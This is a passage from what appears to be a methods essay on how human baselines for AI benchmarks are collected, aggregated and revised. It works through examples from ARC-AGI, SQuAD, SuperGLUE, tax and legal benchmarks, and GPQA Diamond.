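The response format also affects the comparison. On four of the benchmarks, *HumanVQA* replaced the two-option format with the original answer options, up to five per question. Human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, and models lost more, 18 to 26 points. A human score from the two-option test would be far too high a bar for a model choosing from the full list.

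Burnell and colleagues ask for equal access to tools, but it is less clear what counts as equal. They also want to test each system as a whole, including any built-in tools, and they note that researchers usually restrict people's tools to keep the test controlled. A person without a calculator may then be compared with a system that can run code. Similarly, candidates take the bar exam without notes, but Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect takes it open-book because it has absorbed so much text in training. Restricting people's tools makes sense in a study of unaided thinking, but people should have the tools they use at work if the question is whether a model can do their job as well as they can.

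### Pay and exclusions

Paying people for correct answers seems to help a little. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of how people solve problems with and without AI, ran one pilot with a reward for correct answers and one without. The group with the reward had higher average accuracy on mathematics questions in 19 of 27 combinations of question set, model and way of working, compared with the 13 or 14 expected by chance. In many of these combinations people were working with an AI model, so the result is only indirect evidence about people working alone.

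A claim that a model has surpassed humans requires human scores that reflect ability and not boredom, and a bonus for correct answers makes this more likely. Flat pay may be closer to ordinary working conditions, where most people don't earn more for each correct answer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives a safety reason for encouraging effort, which is that a model may appear more dangerous than it is if experts perform poorly because they weren't motivated.

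Researchers can also raise the human score by removing people who weren't trying. *GAIN* included dummy scenarios that told workers which answer to choose, so anyone who chose another was probably not reading. *HumanVQA* used eight attention checks, and nobody in the final online sample of 100 had failed more than two. It also rejected people who couldn't finish the session in time, which may have removed some slow but careful participants.

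Excluding careless people is reasonable when a study measures what people can do, but harder to defend when it measures how reliably they work, since lapses of attention are part of human performance. It also biases the comparison in people's favor if a model's failed runs still count. Yin and colleagues, for example, count a model's run even if it crashes or exceeds its time limit. To avoid suspicion that they chose the exclusions to get a particular result, researchers can set the rule before they see any scores and base it on attention checks rather than the test score.

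### Participants who use AI

A newer risk is that paid participants will ask an AI model for the answers. The human score then becomes partly a model score. Suppose that people would score $H$ on their own and the model scores $M$. If a share $q$ of participants simply hand in the model's work, and they are otherwise typical of the group, the measured human score is

$$H_{\text{measured}} = (1-q)H + qM,$$

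and the measured gap is

$$M - H_{\text{measured}} = (1-q)(M-H).$$

If people would score 70% on their own, the model scores 90%, and one participant in five copies its answers, the measured human score is 74%. The model's lead shrinks from 20 points to 16. When the model is worse than people, copying lowers the human score instead. If participants only copy, AI use can narrow the gap but can't change who is ahead. It could change who is ahead if participants checked and corrected the model's answers, because a person and a model together may do better than either alone.

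Older human scores are less likely to include work done by AI. When the students took the WebArena test, the best model in the paper completed about 14% of the tasks, so the students had little to gain from handing the work to a model. Anyone testing people on a similar benchmark today has to assume that a participant could have an agent do much of it.

There is little direct evidence on how often participants cheat by using chatbots. *ChatBench* looked at whether rewards might encourage cheating and found no sign of it, but this is weaker evidence than a measured rate because a participant can copy a chatbot's answer without leaving an obvious trace. Bonuses need particular care because they also reward successful cheating. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes an example description of a human test in which participants may use the internet but not AI assistants. Such a rule makes the intended conditions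 clear, but someone working at home can break it.

Supervision is a stronger safeguard. *HumanVQA* tested 20 more people in person and used a webcam to record where they looked. Yin and colleagues logged clicks, keystrokes and when participants switched to or from a window. Such records could reveal long absences or answers that appear all at once. Supervised tests cost more and usually involve fewer people, so it may work best to test a large online sample and check its scores against those of a smaller supervised group.

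### What to disclose about a human baseline

Readers can judge these choices only if developers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets two levels of disclosure for human baselines:

| | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias, such as taking all experts from one research group |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and important differences from the AI test |
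| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the researchers motivated people, time spent on a typical question, and any problems, such as low effort |

The developer has to include all of this in its own report on the model, even if another organisation tested the people or has already published the details. Readers would then avoid much of the searching through footnotes that the OSWorld score requires. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison, such as a stronger model's score or a threshold set by experts.

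By these standards, *WebArena* does fairly well for a benchmark paper from 2023. It reports the number of students tested, their field, their average time and the types of mistakes they made, but not how the researchers recruited or paid them, or whether they had a time limit. Yin and colleagues also describe recruitment, pay, previous involvement with the websites and differences between individuals.

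The standard should add separate entries for practice and for excluded participants, although a developer could report both as differences from the AI test. In the browser study, the human lead over the best model doubled after participants repeated each task once.

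## How human answers become a single score

The human score can differ by tens of points depending on the aggregation rule (the method for combining many people's answers), even with the same tasks and people.

### Five human scores from one table of answers

Suppose five people answer five yes-or-no questions. In this invented table, 1 is a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

| Person | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Right answers |
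|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| People who were right | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 13 |

Common aggregation rules give five different human scores:

| Aggregation rule | What counts | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Q1 and Q2, where most people were right | 40% |
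| Average person | 13 right answers out of 25 | 52% |
| Best single person | A, B or C, with 3 out of 5 | 60% |
| At least two people solved it | Q1 to Q4 | 80% |
| At least one person solved it | All five questions | 100% |

A model that gets three of the five questions right scores 60%. It beats the average person and the majority vote, ties with the best person, and scores 40 points below the group if the group gets credit for a question when anyone answers it correctly. *TasteVal* takes the best attempt on each task, which gives the same result as this last rule when answers are marked only right or wrong.

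A majority vote raises the human score when most people are right and lowers it when most are wrong. If five people each have an 80% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

The "at least one" rule also depends on how many people try. If each person solves a task with probability $p$, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ people solves it is

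$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If one person in five can solve a task, there is an 89% chance that someone in a group of ten will solve it. Researchers can therefore raise this kind of human score by testing more people of the same ability.

The average score suits claims about a typical person, and the best individual score suits claims that a model beats everyone in the study. A majority vote is a fair standard if the model would replace a panel that votes. The "at least one" and "at least two" rules are good for checking that a task is possible, but they are a poor guide to how well any one person would do.

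### ARC-AGI-1: 64% or 98%

The ARC benchmarks show the effect of changing the scoring rules between versions. François Chollet introduced the first, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation runs the series. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

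*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the original private tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study of the public tasks, found a very different result. It tested 1,729 online workers, 946 of them on the 400 tasks of the public evaluation set. Most people received five tasks, so about ten people attempted each one. They had three tries per task and learned after each try whether they were right.

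| Tries allowed | Average success rate | Tasks solved by at least one person |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 64.2% | 98.8% |

The right-hand figures, which LeGris and colleagues call the human "best", are not the scores of a single top performer, because nobody attempted more than a small fraction of the 400 tasks. About a third of the participants solved every evaluation task they tried, and a sixth solved none.

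Dropouts make the average less certain. Of the 946 people, 242 left before finishing, perhaps because of difficulty, boredom or technical trouble. If they had failed all the tasks they skipped, the average would be 55.9%, and if they had solved them all, it would be 68.9%. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic. The share of tasks that at least one person solved is less sensitive to dropouts, since extra attempts can raise but not lower it.

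The gap between 64% and 98% has several possible causes. The two private testers were probably stronger than typical online workers, and they worked on different tasks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), who made the benchmark, acknowledge in *ARC-AGI-2* that they had no official human score measured under consistent conditions for the hidden tasks.

This left "human level" open to interpretation when models improved. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on a set of hidden tasks, and 88% with far more computing power. Chollet and colleagues write that it surpassed the "nominal human baseline". It scored well above the average online worker but well below both private testers. The best models have since reached 98.5%, according to the November 2026 table in ARC Prize's *Results*. That is half a point above the better tester and a point and a half below the pair's combined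 score, but the tasks were not the same, so the half-point lead means little.

### ARC-AGI-2: a human score of 100% by selection

For the second version, the foundation tested 407 members of the public in supervised sessions. They received $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each task they solved. Across all candidate tasks, they solved 62% of the grids they attempted. Viewing a task for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so people who gave up quickly lowered this figure.

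The foundation then kept only tasks for which at least two people, working independently, had solved at least one test grid within their first two tries. Chollet and colleagues report that, after this selection and further checks, each remaining task had been solved by at least two of the two to ten people who attempted it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 comes from this result, which was nearly guaranteed because the foundation had removed tasks that fell short.

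The rule lets through tasks that most people fail. If ten people try a task and each has probability $p$ of solving it, the chance that at least two succeed is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}-10\,p\,(1-p)^{9}.$$

Under this rule, a task that one person in five can solve would pass 62% of the time. A benchmark made up entirely of such tasks would have a human score of 100%, although the average person would score 20%.

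People did much better than that. For the selected tasks, Chollet and colleagues report that 75% of human attempts succeeded when results were aggregated by task, and that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. These figures are closer to what a reader would expect a human score to mean. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, about 20 points above the 75% success rate and four points below the panel's score.

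*ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that ARC-AGI-2's 100% doesn't mean the same as the 98% listed for people on ARC-AGI-1. A reader who compares the two would conclude that people found the second version easier, though its makers deliberately made it harder. The post also objects that a task could pass the selection rule if people had solved only part of it. That is true of the first screening, but Chollet and colleagues describe a later check in which two testers completed every task in the evaluation sets. The post is still right that the two percentages differ in meaning, because the 100% is a panel's combined result and no member of the panel achieved that score.

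Human scores on the two versions are hard to compare. The average success rate was 64% on the easier version and 75% on the harder one, but the first group worked online for $10 and a possible $1 bonus, while the second worked at a test centre for much higher pay. The harder version also excluded the tasks that people couldn't solve.

### ARC-AGI-3: counting actions

The third version replaced grid puzzles with 135 small games. In each game, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a coloured grid, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it.

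A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. For each level, let $h$ be the human reference number of actions and $a$ the model's. The level score is

$$S=\min\!\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right),$$

and it is zero if the model doesn't finish the level. If the reference is 10 actions, a model that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The cap stops a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. (The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text and the current documentation from ARC Prize both give 115% as the maximum.)

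Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, and the weights add up to 15. Suppose a model matches the human reference on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1+2+3+4\times 0.25}{15}\approx 47\%.$$

A game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model finished, which would be 67% here. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

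When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the human reference was the second-best person on each level. On 14 April the foundation replaced this with the median person and raised the cap from 100% to 115%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The same update included new versions of 15 public games. As of late November, the changelog lists no later change to the scoring.

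ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. On at least one level, players had to guess at an early choice that determined whether they could still finish in the fewest actions, so the second-best person's result was partly luck. Under the old cap, a player who was much faster than the reference on every level but one would still score below 100%. The foundation estimates that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and models. That was a small effect on scores at the time, but the changes also mean that a score of 100% no longer requires keeping up with one of the fastest people.

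The median covers only the people who finished the level. If four people finish, the reference is the third fastest. If only two finish, it is the slower of the two, and the other eight people don't affect it. With two or three finishers, the old and new rules pick the same person. The person chosen can differ from level to level, so the reference for a whole game may combine several players.

### What 100% and 70.3% mean for GPT-6.2 Astra

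In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in an adapted test set-up and 70.3% in the standard one. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these figures from the foundation. Neither score is the percentage of games the model solved or the percentage of people it beat.

A score of 100% means that the model finished every level and was at least as efficient as the median person who finished, on a weighted average within each game. ARC Prize describes it as matching or beating the median on every level, which was true of the original scoring. Since April, however, a model can offset extra actions on one level by using fewer on others. In a five-level game, it could take 30% more actions than the reference on the fourth level and still score 100% if it earned the maximum on the other four.

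The score also can't show how far ahead a model is, because no game counts for more than 100%. Action counts are more informative. At the launch of an earlier model in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model had used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Many different results could produce the 70.3%. A model that finished every level but took 19% more actions than the reference on each would score about 70%. So would a model that played 70% of the games perfectly and completed no levels in the rest. Readers need the results for individual games to tell these cases apart.

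A score of 70.3% also does not mean that the model did worse than most people. In the foundation's data for the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the benchmark's own scale. If that is about right, GPT-6.2 Astra is well ahead of the average tester in both set-ups.

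The human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures something different from a model's score of 100%. The human figure means that at least two people finished each game, however many actions they took. A model's score grades one player's results on every game. When the foundation launched the benchmark, it contrasted the human 100% with model scores below 1%. In *momom2's shortform*, a forum user calls this comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose measures that would produce the gap they wanted. The accusation goes too far, because even the average tester's estimated 48% was far above any model's score at the time. But the critic is right that the human 100% was not an average score, and that the cap hides most of any superhuman lead.

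The foundation stops a model once it uses five times the median number of actions on a level, which may also have lowered models' scores. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the loss negligible, since such a slow level would score at most 4% anyway. But players have to finish one level to reach the next, so a stopped model also misses the later, more valuable levels, which it might have played well. People instead had a time limit of 30 minutes per game.

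The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, according to ARC Prize. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the adapted one. OpenAI based its announcement of an "AGI era" on the higher figure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

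The standard set-up is useful for comparing models from different companies because they all get the same interface. The adapted set-up seems closer to the conditions for people, since human players remember the reasoning behind their last move and the testers weren't asked to rely on written notes. Neither set-up changes the human reference, so a developer should report both scores and label each one.

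### Grading people against other people

On the ARC benchmarks, a program can check whether a grid is right. Many language benchmarks have no such independent check. Their answer keys consist of other people's answers, so the human score measures agreement between people as well as ability.

SQuAD, an early example, is a reading test in which the answer to each question is a short passage from a Wikipedia article. For SQuAD 1.1, released in 2016, at least three online workers answered each question in the test sets. The researchers treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the others as the answer key. Declerck and colleagues argue that this method probably understated how well people could read.

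Suppose three people are asked when a bridge opened and mark "19 March 1932", "March 1932" and "1932". All three have understood the text, but under a rule that requires the same words, each is wrong when graded against the other two.

Adding reference answers raises the human score even if nobody reads any better. Imagine that each question has two acceptable wordings, that 60% of people choose the first and 40% the second, and that an answer passes if it matches any reference. With two references, a person passes with probability

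$$0.6\,(1-0.4^2)+0.4\,(1-0.6^2)=0.76 .$$

With four references, the same calculation gives 93%. A model that always chooses the more common wording passes 84% of the time with two references and 97% with four. Its answers are no more correct than people's, but it scores eight points higher than they do with two references and four points higher with four.

The model gets a further advantage if researchers grade it against all the reference answers, including the one they held back as the human attempt. They can avoid this by excluding that answer when they grade the model too, and repeating the calculation with each person's answer held back in turn.

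SQuAD 2.0 changed both the test and the aggregation rule. It added questions that the text doesn't answer, collected an average of 4.8 answers per question, and used the majority answer as the human attempt. Taking the majority removes unusual wordings and careless mistakes, so the result will usually match the answer key more often than one person's answer. We therefore can't use the difference between the human scores on versions 1.1 and 2.0 to measure how much harder the new questions were. By 2023 the best systems led the human exact-match score by 8.3 points on version 1.1 and 4.1 points on version 2.0, and the rule change may also explain part of the difference between those leads.

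### The 2023 critique of "superhuman" language scores

Declerck and colleagues found similar problems in SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests. The best systems had passed the human score on six of them. In most of the tests, people had answered only a sample of the questions, and the rules for combining their answers varied. For the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the human score of 80% is the average of four individual results. For most of the other tests, it is based on a majority vote, usually of five people. SuperGLUE's overall human score therefore averages individual results on one test with majority-vote results on others.

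A majority vote could score much higher than a typical voter. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the majority answer of five people was correct 93.6% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each person alone would have scored about 79%. The true individual score is probably higher, because people tend to make mistakes on the same hard questions, but a model that matched the panel would still have been better than its typical member.

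Pay also varied. Workers earned about $3.60 an hour on one reading test and $23.75 on six other tests. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains some of the low human scores. They also found mistakes in the answer keys. One passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the key lists "true" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. On a question about what affects an object's motion, the key lists "mass of the object" as right and "the object's mass" as wrong. A careful reader loses points on such questions, while a model trained on similar data may have learned patterns that predict the faulty key.

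People can disagree about an answer without any of them making a mistake. Declerck and colleagues stress that a sentence can be ambiguous, that people bring different knowledge and cultural backgrounds to it, and that the answers to some questions, such as whether a comment is hateful, depend partly on the reader. In these cases, scoring against a single right answer marks part of the population as wrong. They suggest evaluating against several groups of annotators, the people who label the data, instead of combining all their judgements into one answer key.

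The critique is convincing that the comparisons prove little, but several of SuperGLUE's procedures favoured people. Majority votes removed many individual errors, and for six of the tests, only workers who had scored at or above the median in a practice round could take part. Nobody knows whether these advantages outweighed the low pay and faulty answer keys on other tests. Declerck and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not establish superhuman performance, nor that people are still better.

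Their most practical recommendation is to publish each person's answers. Readers can then calculate the average, the majority vote and the best score themselves, and regrade the answers if someone corrects the answer key. LeGris and colleagues did this for ARC-AGI-1, and the ARC Prize Foundation has released the human replays for its 25 public games. The 42% completion rate above comes from that data.

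### Testing a lead when the answer key has mistakes

Faulty answer keys don't rule out a superhuman claim altogether. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021), Xu, Walder and Xu proposed a way to show that a classifier, a model that assigns labels, is more accurate than the average annotator even when nobody knows the true labels. Their method sets an upper limit on the annotators' accuracy and a lower limit on the model's, then checks whether the model's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit.

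Start with the people. Two annotators who are both right must agree with each other. Let each have accuracy $a$, and let $A$ be the share of items on which they agree. If one person's being right makes it no less likely that the other is right, both are right on at least $a^2$ of the items. So

$$a^2\le A, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad a\le\sqrt{A}.$$

If annotators agree on 81% of items, their accuracy is at most 90%. It may be lower, since they can agree on a wrong answer.

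Researchers measure the share of items, $L$, on which the model matches a combined human label, such as the majority vote. Some of those matches may be shared mistakes, but the model may also be right on some items where the vote is wrong. If such items are at least as common as shared mistakes, the model's true accuracy is at least $L$. A model that matches the vote on 93% of items would then be more accurate than the average annotator, whose accuracy is at most 90%.

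Both assumptions can fail. The first is usually reasonable, because some items are easier than others and people tend to get the same ones right. It would be doubtful if the annotators specialized in different subjects and each was right where the others were wrong. The calculation also assumes that the annotators are about equally accurate. A full analysis has to allow for differences between them and for the limited number of items.

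The second assumption is the weak point for the benchmarks that Declerck and colleagues criticise. A model trained on labels from similar annotators may learn to repeat their mistakes. If the combined label is wrong on a share $e$ of the items and the model copies every mistake, its true accuracy is $L-e$. In the example, mistakes in 4% of the labels could lower the model's true accuracy to 89%, below the annotators' limit of 90%, and the proof would fail.

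Researchers can test this assumption by asking experts to check a random sample of the items without seeing the model's answer or the original label. If the experts reject some labels, and the model gives the correct answer on those items more often than it gives the rejected label, the claim is much stronger. It would still apply only to the average annotator, because a majority vote of the same annotators, or the best one among them, could be more accurate than the model.

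## When an old human score can stand for a revised benchmark

Testing people is expensive, so benchmark makers often want to keep the old human score after a revision. Whether they can keep it depends on what changed and how much of the original human data was saved.

| What changed | What to do about the human score | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer key or scorer | Grade the old answers again | The answers themselves, since marks alone are no help |
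| Instructions, inputs, answer options, tools, time limit or environment | Have people do the affected tasks again | New participants |
| The makers removed tasks | Recalculate over the tasks that remain | Human results for each task |
| The makers replaced or added tasks | Test people on the new tasks, because the old score says nothing about them | New participants |

Most revisions mix several of these changes, so it is best to sort the tasks one by one. A task with a new scorer and a new instruction needs new participants.

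### Changes to the answer key or scorer

The distinction between regrading old answers and collecting new ones comes from *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026). Xiao and Cai audited nine benchmarks in which a model applies written rules, such as tax law, to particular cases. They published their corrections as BAR (Benchmark Audit and Revision), which labels each correction by whether existing answers can be rescored. A corrected scorer can grade an old answer if the rules, the question and the facts of the case haven't changed, because the answer still responds to the same problem.

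Xiao and Cai's most dramatic example is a set of 96 tax questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks. The scorer deleted decimal points before comparing amounts. When a model answered $259,487.13 and the key had $259,487, the scorer turned $259,487.13 into 25,948,713 and rejected the answer. It also rejected every answer to the four questions whose correct amount was zero. It accepted eight or nine answers from each of three models. After Xiao and Cai fixed both faults and graded the same answers again, the totals rose to between 87 and 91. Each model gained more than 80 percentage points, and a different model came first.

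Xiao and Cai rescored only models, but the same method would work for people. The old scorer would have accepted most answers from people who rounded to whole dollars, so the repair would barely change their score. It would have rejected almost every answer from people who wrote out the cents, and they would gain as much as the models did. Working out how much of a low score came from the decimal points requires the saved answers, because a percentage alone doesn't show it.

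Less dramatic errors also affect comparisons. In RuleArena Tax, another of the benchmarks, the program that produced the answer key ignored a line telling the taxpayer to enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative number. In one case the key lists a refund of $387, but a taxpayer who followed the form would owe $703. Correcting this changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. One model went from 209 accepted answers to 224 and another from 195 to 220, so the gap between them shrank from 14 answers to four.

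Rescoring can also lower a score. The scorer for ConditionalQA, a test on policy documents, left questions out of the total if a model's answer was missing from the file. When Xiao and Cai counted those answers as wrong, one model's score fell from 58.0% to 47.2%. People also skip questions or leave early, so a fair comparison has to treat missing answers the same way for people and models.

Two problems can prevent researchers from regrading people's answers. First, the records may be missing. Researchers need the text of each answer for a written test, or the final files or settings for a computer task. Second, participants may have received feedback during the test. In the large ARC-AGI-1 study, for example, participants learned after each try whether they were right. If the answer key for a task had been wrong, a person with the correct answer would have been marked wrong and switched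 to a worse one. Researchers could regrade the first tries, but the later ones would be responses to false feedback.

### Changes to the task itself

Regrading old responses doesn't help when a revision changes what the test-taker sees. Some LegalBench questions include an extract from a tax statute that omits the rates needed for the answer. Adding the rates would clearly improve the questions, but it would give new test-takers information that earlier ones never had. In RuleArena Airline, a question about baggage fees can have several defensible answers because it doesn't say how to allocate the bags. An instruction to find the cheapest allocation would leave only one answer, but it would also change the problem being solved. Xiao and Cai therefore require new responses in both cases.

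One of Xiao and Cai's experiments suggests caution about assuming that a correction can only help and treating the old human score as a minimum. OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, gives models some intermediate amounts as steps already solved, and some of those amounts conflict with the benchmark's own final answers. Xiao and Cai adapted 69 of its cases and ran three models with the original amounts and with corrected ones. The correction raised one model from 50 right answers to 68 and another from 66 to 68, while the third went from 65 to 64. Each model answered each case only once, so a difference of one or two answers may be chance. But one model gained much more than the other two, and nobody could have worked out the new scores from the old ones.

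By this standard, the OSWorld tasks whose instructions changed in 2025 need new human attempts. Applying the standard strictly, to every corrected typo, seems excessive. Benchmark makers can reasonably keep the old human answers when a change is cosmetic, provided they publish both wordings so that readers can judge the change for themselves.

### Removed and replaced tasks

When a benchmark's makers remove tasks, they can recalculate the human score if they have people's results for each task. Suppose people passed 72 of 100 tasks and the makers then remove ten faulty tasks, two of which people had passed. The new human score is 70 out of 90, or 77.8%. No one has to be retested if the remaining tasks and the test conditions are unchanged.

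If only the total survives, the new score has a range. With $N$ tasks, $P$ human passes and $k$ removals, and with at least $k$ passes and $k$ failures among the old results,

$$\frac{P-k}{N-k}\;\le\; H_{\text{new}}\;\le\;\frac{P}{N-k}.$$

The left side is the value if people passed every removed task, and the right side is the value if they failed every one. In the example, the range is 68.9% to 80.0%. The true value will often be near the top because people usually failed the tasks with faulty scorers. Xiao and Cai ask anyone who excludes cases to report both the original and remaining number, so readers can see how much of the test was removed.

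Replacing a task is different from removing it, because there are no human results for the replacement. Benchmark makers sometimes argue that the new tasks are about as hard as the old ones, but only testing people on them can confirm this.

### A bound for a partly changed benchmark

An old human score can still be informative when most of a benchmark is unchanged. Let $s$ be the share of tasks in the new version that are the same as before, and let $h$ be the human score on those tasks. Let $x$ be the unknown human score on the rest. The score on the whole new version is then

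$$H_{\text{new}} = s\,h + (1-s)\,x .$$

Since $x$ can't be below 0 or above 1,

$$s\,h\;\le\;H_{\text{new}}\;\le\;s\,h+(1-s).$$

If 80% of the tasks are unchanged and people scored 75% on them, their score on the new version would be between 60% and 80%. A model that scores 83% on the new version is ahead of these people, however they would do on the changed tasks. A model below 60% is behind them, and the comparison is undecided for a model at 78%.

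The range is as wide as the share of tasks that changed, $1-s$, so the bound is only useful after small revisions. If half the tasks have changed, the range spans 50 points. The bound also requires the human score on just the unchanged tasks, which may be quite different from the old overall score because benchmark makers tend to revise the tasks that gave people trouble.

For an undecided model, it helps to turn the inequality round. A model with score $M$ is ahead if

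$$x<\frac{M-s\,h}{1-s}.$$

For the model at 78%, the right-hand side is 0.18 divided by 0.2, or 90%. The model leads unless people would solve at least 90% of the changed tasks. A reader who knows that those tasks are hard may find this convincing, but it is still a judgement. If the tasks are multiple-choice with four options, people who knew nothing would still get about 25% of the changed tasks right by guessing, which raises the realistic lower end of the range from 60% to 65%.

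If the developer publishes the model's result on each task, anyone can compare the model with people on the unchanged four-fifths of the tasks without recruiting anyone new. Researchers can also recruit people for just the changed fifth and combine their results with the old ones, if the new participants resemble the original group.

### GPQA Diamond and selection by human success

Recalculating the human score over the remaining tasks is valid only if the benchmark's makers didn't use the human answers to choose those tasks. If they did, the recalculated score is too high. The best-known example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

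Specialists wrote the GPQA questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field scored 65% on the main set of 448 questions. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, after spending an average of more than 30 minutes per question with web access. The makers then selected 198 questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. This subset, GPQA Diamond, is now a standard test for leading models.

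Suppose every expert has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. One expert answers 1,000 questions, and the makers keep the 700 that the expert got right. That expert's score on the selected questions is 100%, but a new expert will still score 70%, because the selected questions are no easier than the rest. Requiring two experts to be right leaves 490 questions, and a third expert still scores 70% on them.

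Real questions vary in difficulty, so selection also removes some hard ones. Let half of the 1,000 questions be easy, with a 90% chance of success for each expert, and half hard, with a 50% chance. Experts again average 70%. Two experts will both be right on about 405 easy questions and 125 hard ones. A new expert's expected score on these 530 is

$$\frac{405\times 0.9+125\times 0.5}{530}\approx 81\% .$$

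The selected questions are easier for experts, so the new score is above 70%, but it is well below the 100% that the original pair scored.

For GPQA there are three expert scores, and they differ much as this reasoning predicts:

| Experts | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original checkers | Full set | 65% |
| Original checkers | Diamond | 81.3% |
| New panel recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | Just under 70% |

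The 81.3% comes from LabIndex, an online index of benchmarks. It would be 100% if both checkers had to answer every Diamond question correctly, so the makers may have counted checkers as correct if they recognised their mistake afterwards. LabIndex also reports that experts' accuracy on the full set rises from 65% to 74% if such clear mistakes are disregarded. Models get no credit for realising later that they were wrong.

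The new panel dates from September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and that its o1 model surpassed them. o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt per question. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* quotes a report in *Nature* that puts the experts at "just under 70%". o1's score is four points below the original checkers' 81.3%. OpenAI's panel is the right comparison in one important respect, because its answers did not influence which questions were in the test.

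OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether each expert answered only questions in their own subject. The blog post *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026) argues that beating a biologist at physics questions would not be superhuman. This objection applies only if the experts answered questions outside their own fields, in which case 70% is a low bar for a claim about specialists.

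Later writers have attached these scores to the wrong tests. Many quote an expert score of 69.7% on Diamond, which is what 138 right answers out of 198 would give. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a widely available implementation of the test, attributes this score to the original GPQA paper, but the blog post's author couldn't find it in the preprint. It is probably the score of OpenAI's panel. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* both give 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts as scores on Diamond, although these come from the full set. The selection of questions for Diamond should have widened the gap between the two scores, since it kept questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong.

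For current models, the choice of human score affects only the size of their lead. LabIndex lists a best score of 94.1% in June 2026, 13 points above the original checkers' score and 29 points above the score from the full set.

Diamond has also had a small revision, which illustrates the bound. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of correct and faulty solutions for research on AI oversight. Its science questions come from Diamond, with seven of the 198 dropped and the answer choices changed in 19, leaving 191 questions, 172 of them unchanged. Suppose OpenAI's panel answered 138 of the original 198 correctly, but nobody knows which ones. At worst, the panel originally got all 26 dropped or changed questions right and would get the 19 changed ones wrong in their new form, scoring 112 out of 191, or 59%. At best, it originally got all 26 wrong and would now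 get the 19 changed ones right, scoring 157 out of 191, or 82%. A model scoring 77% on the revised set could be ahead of or behind the panel, but one scoring 94% would be ahead. If the panel's result on each question were known, the range would shrink from 24 percentage points to 10.

### How MMMU-Pro estimated its human score

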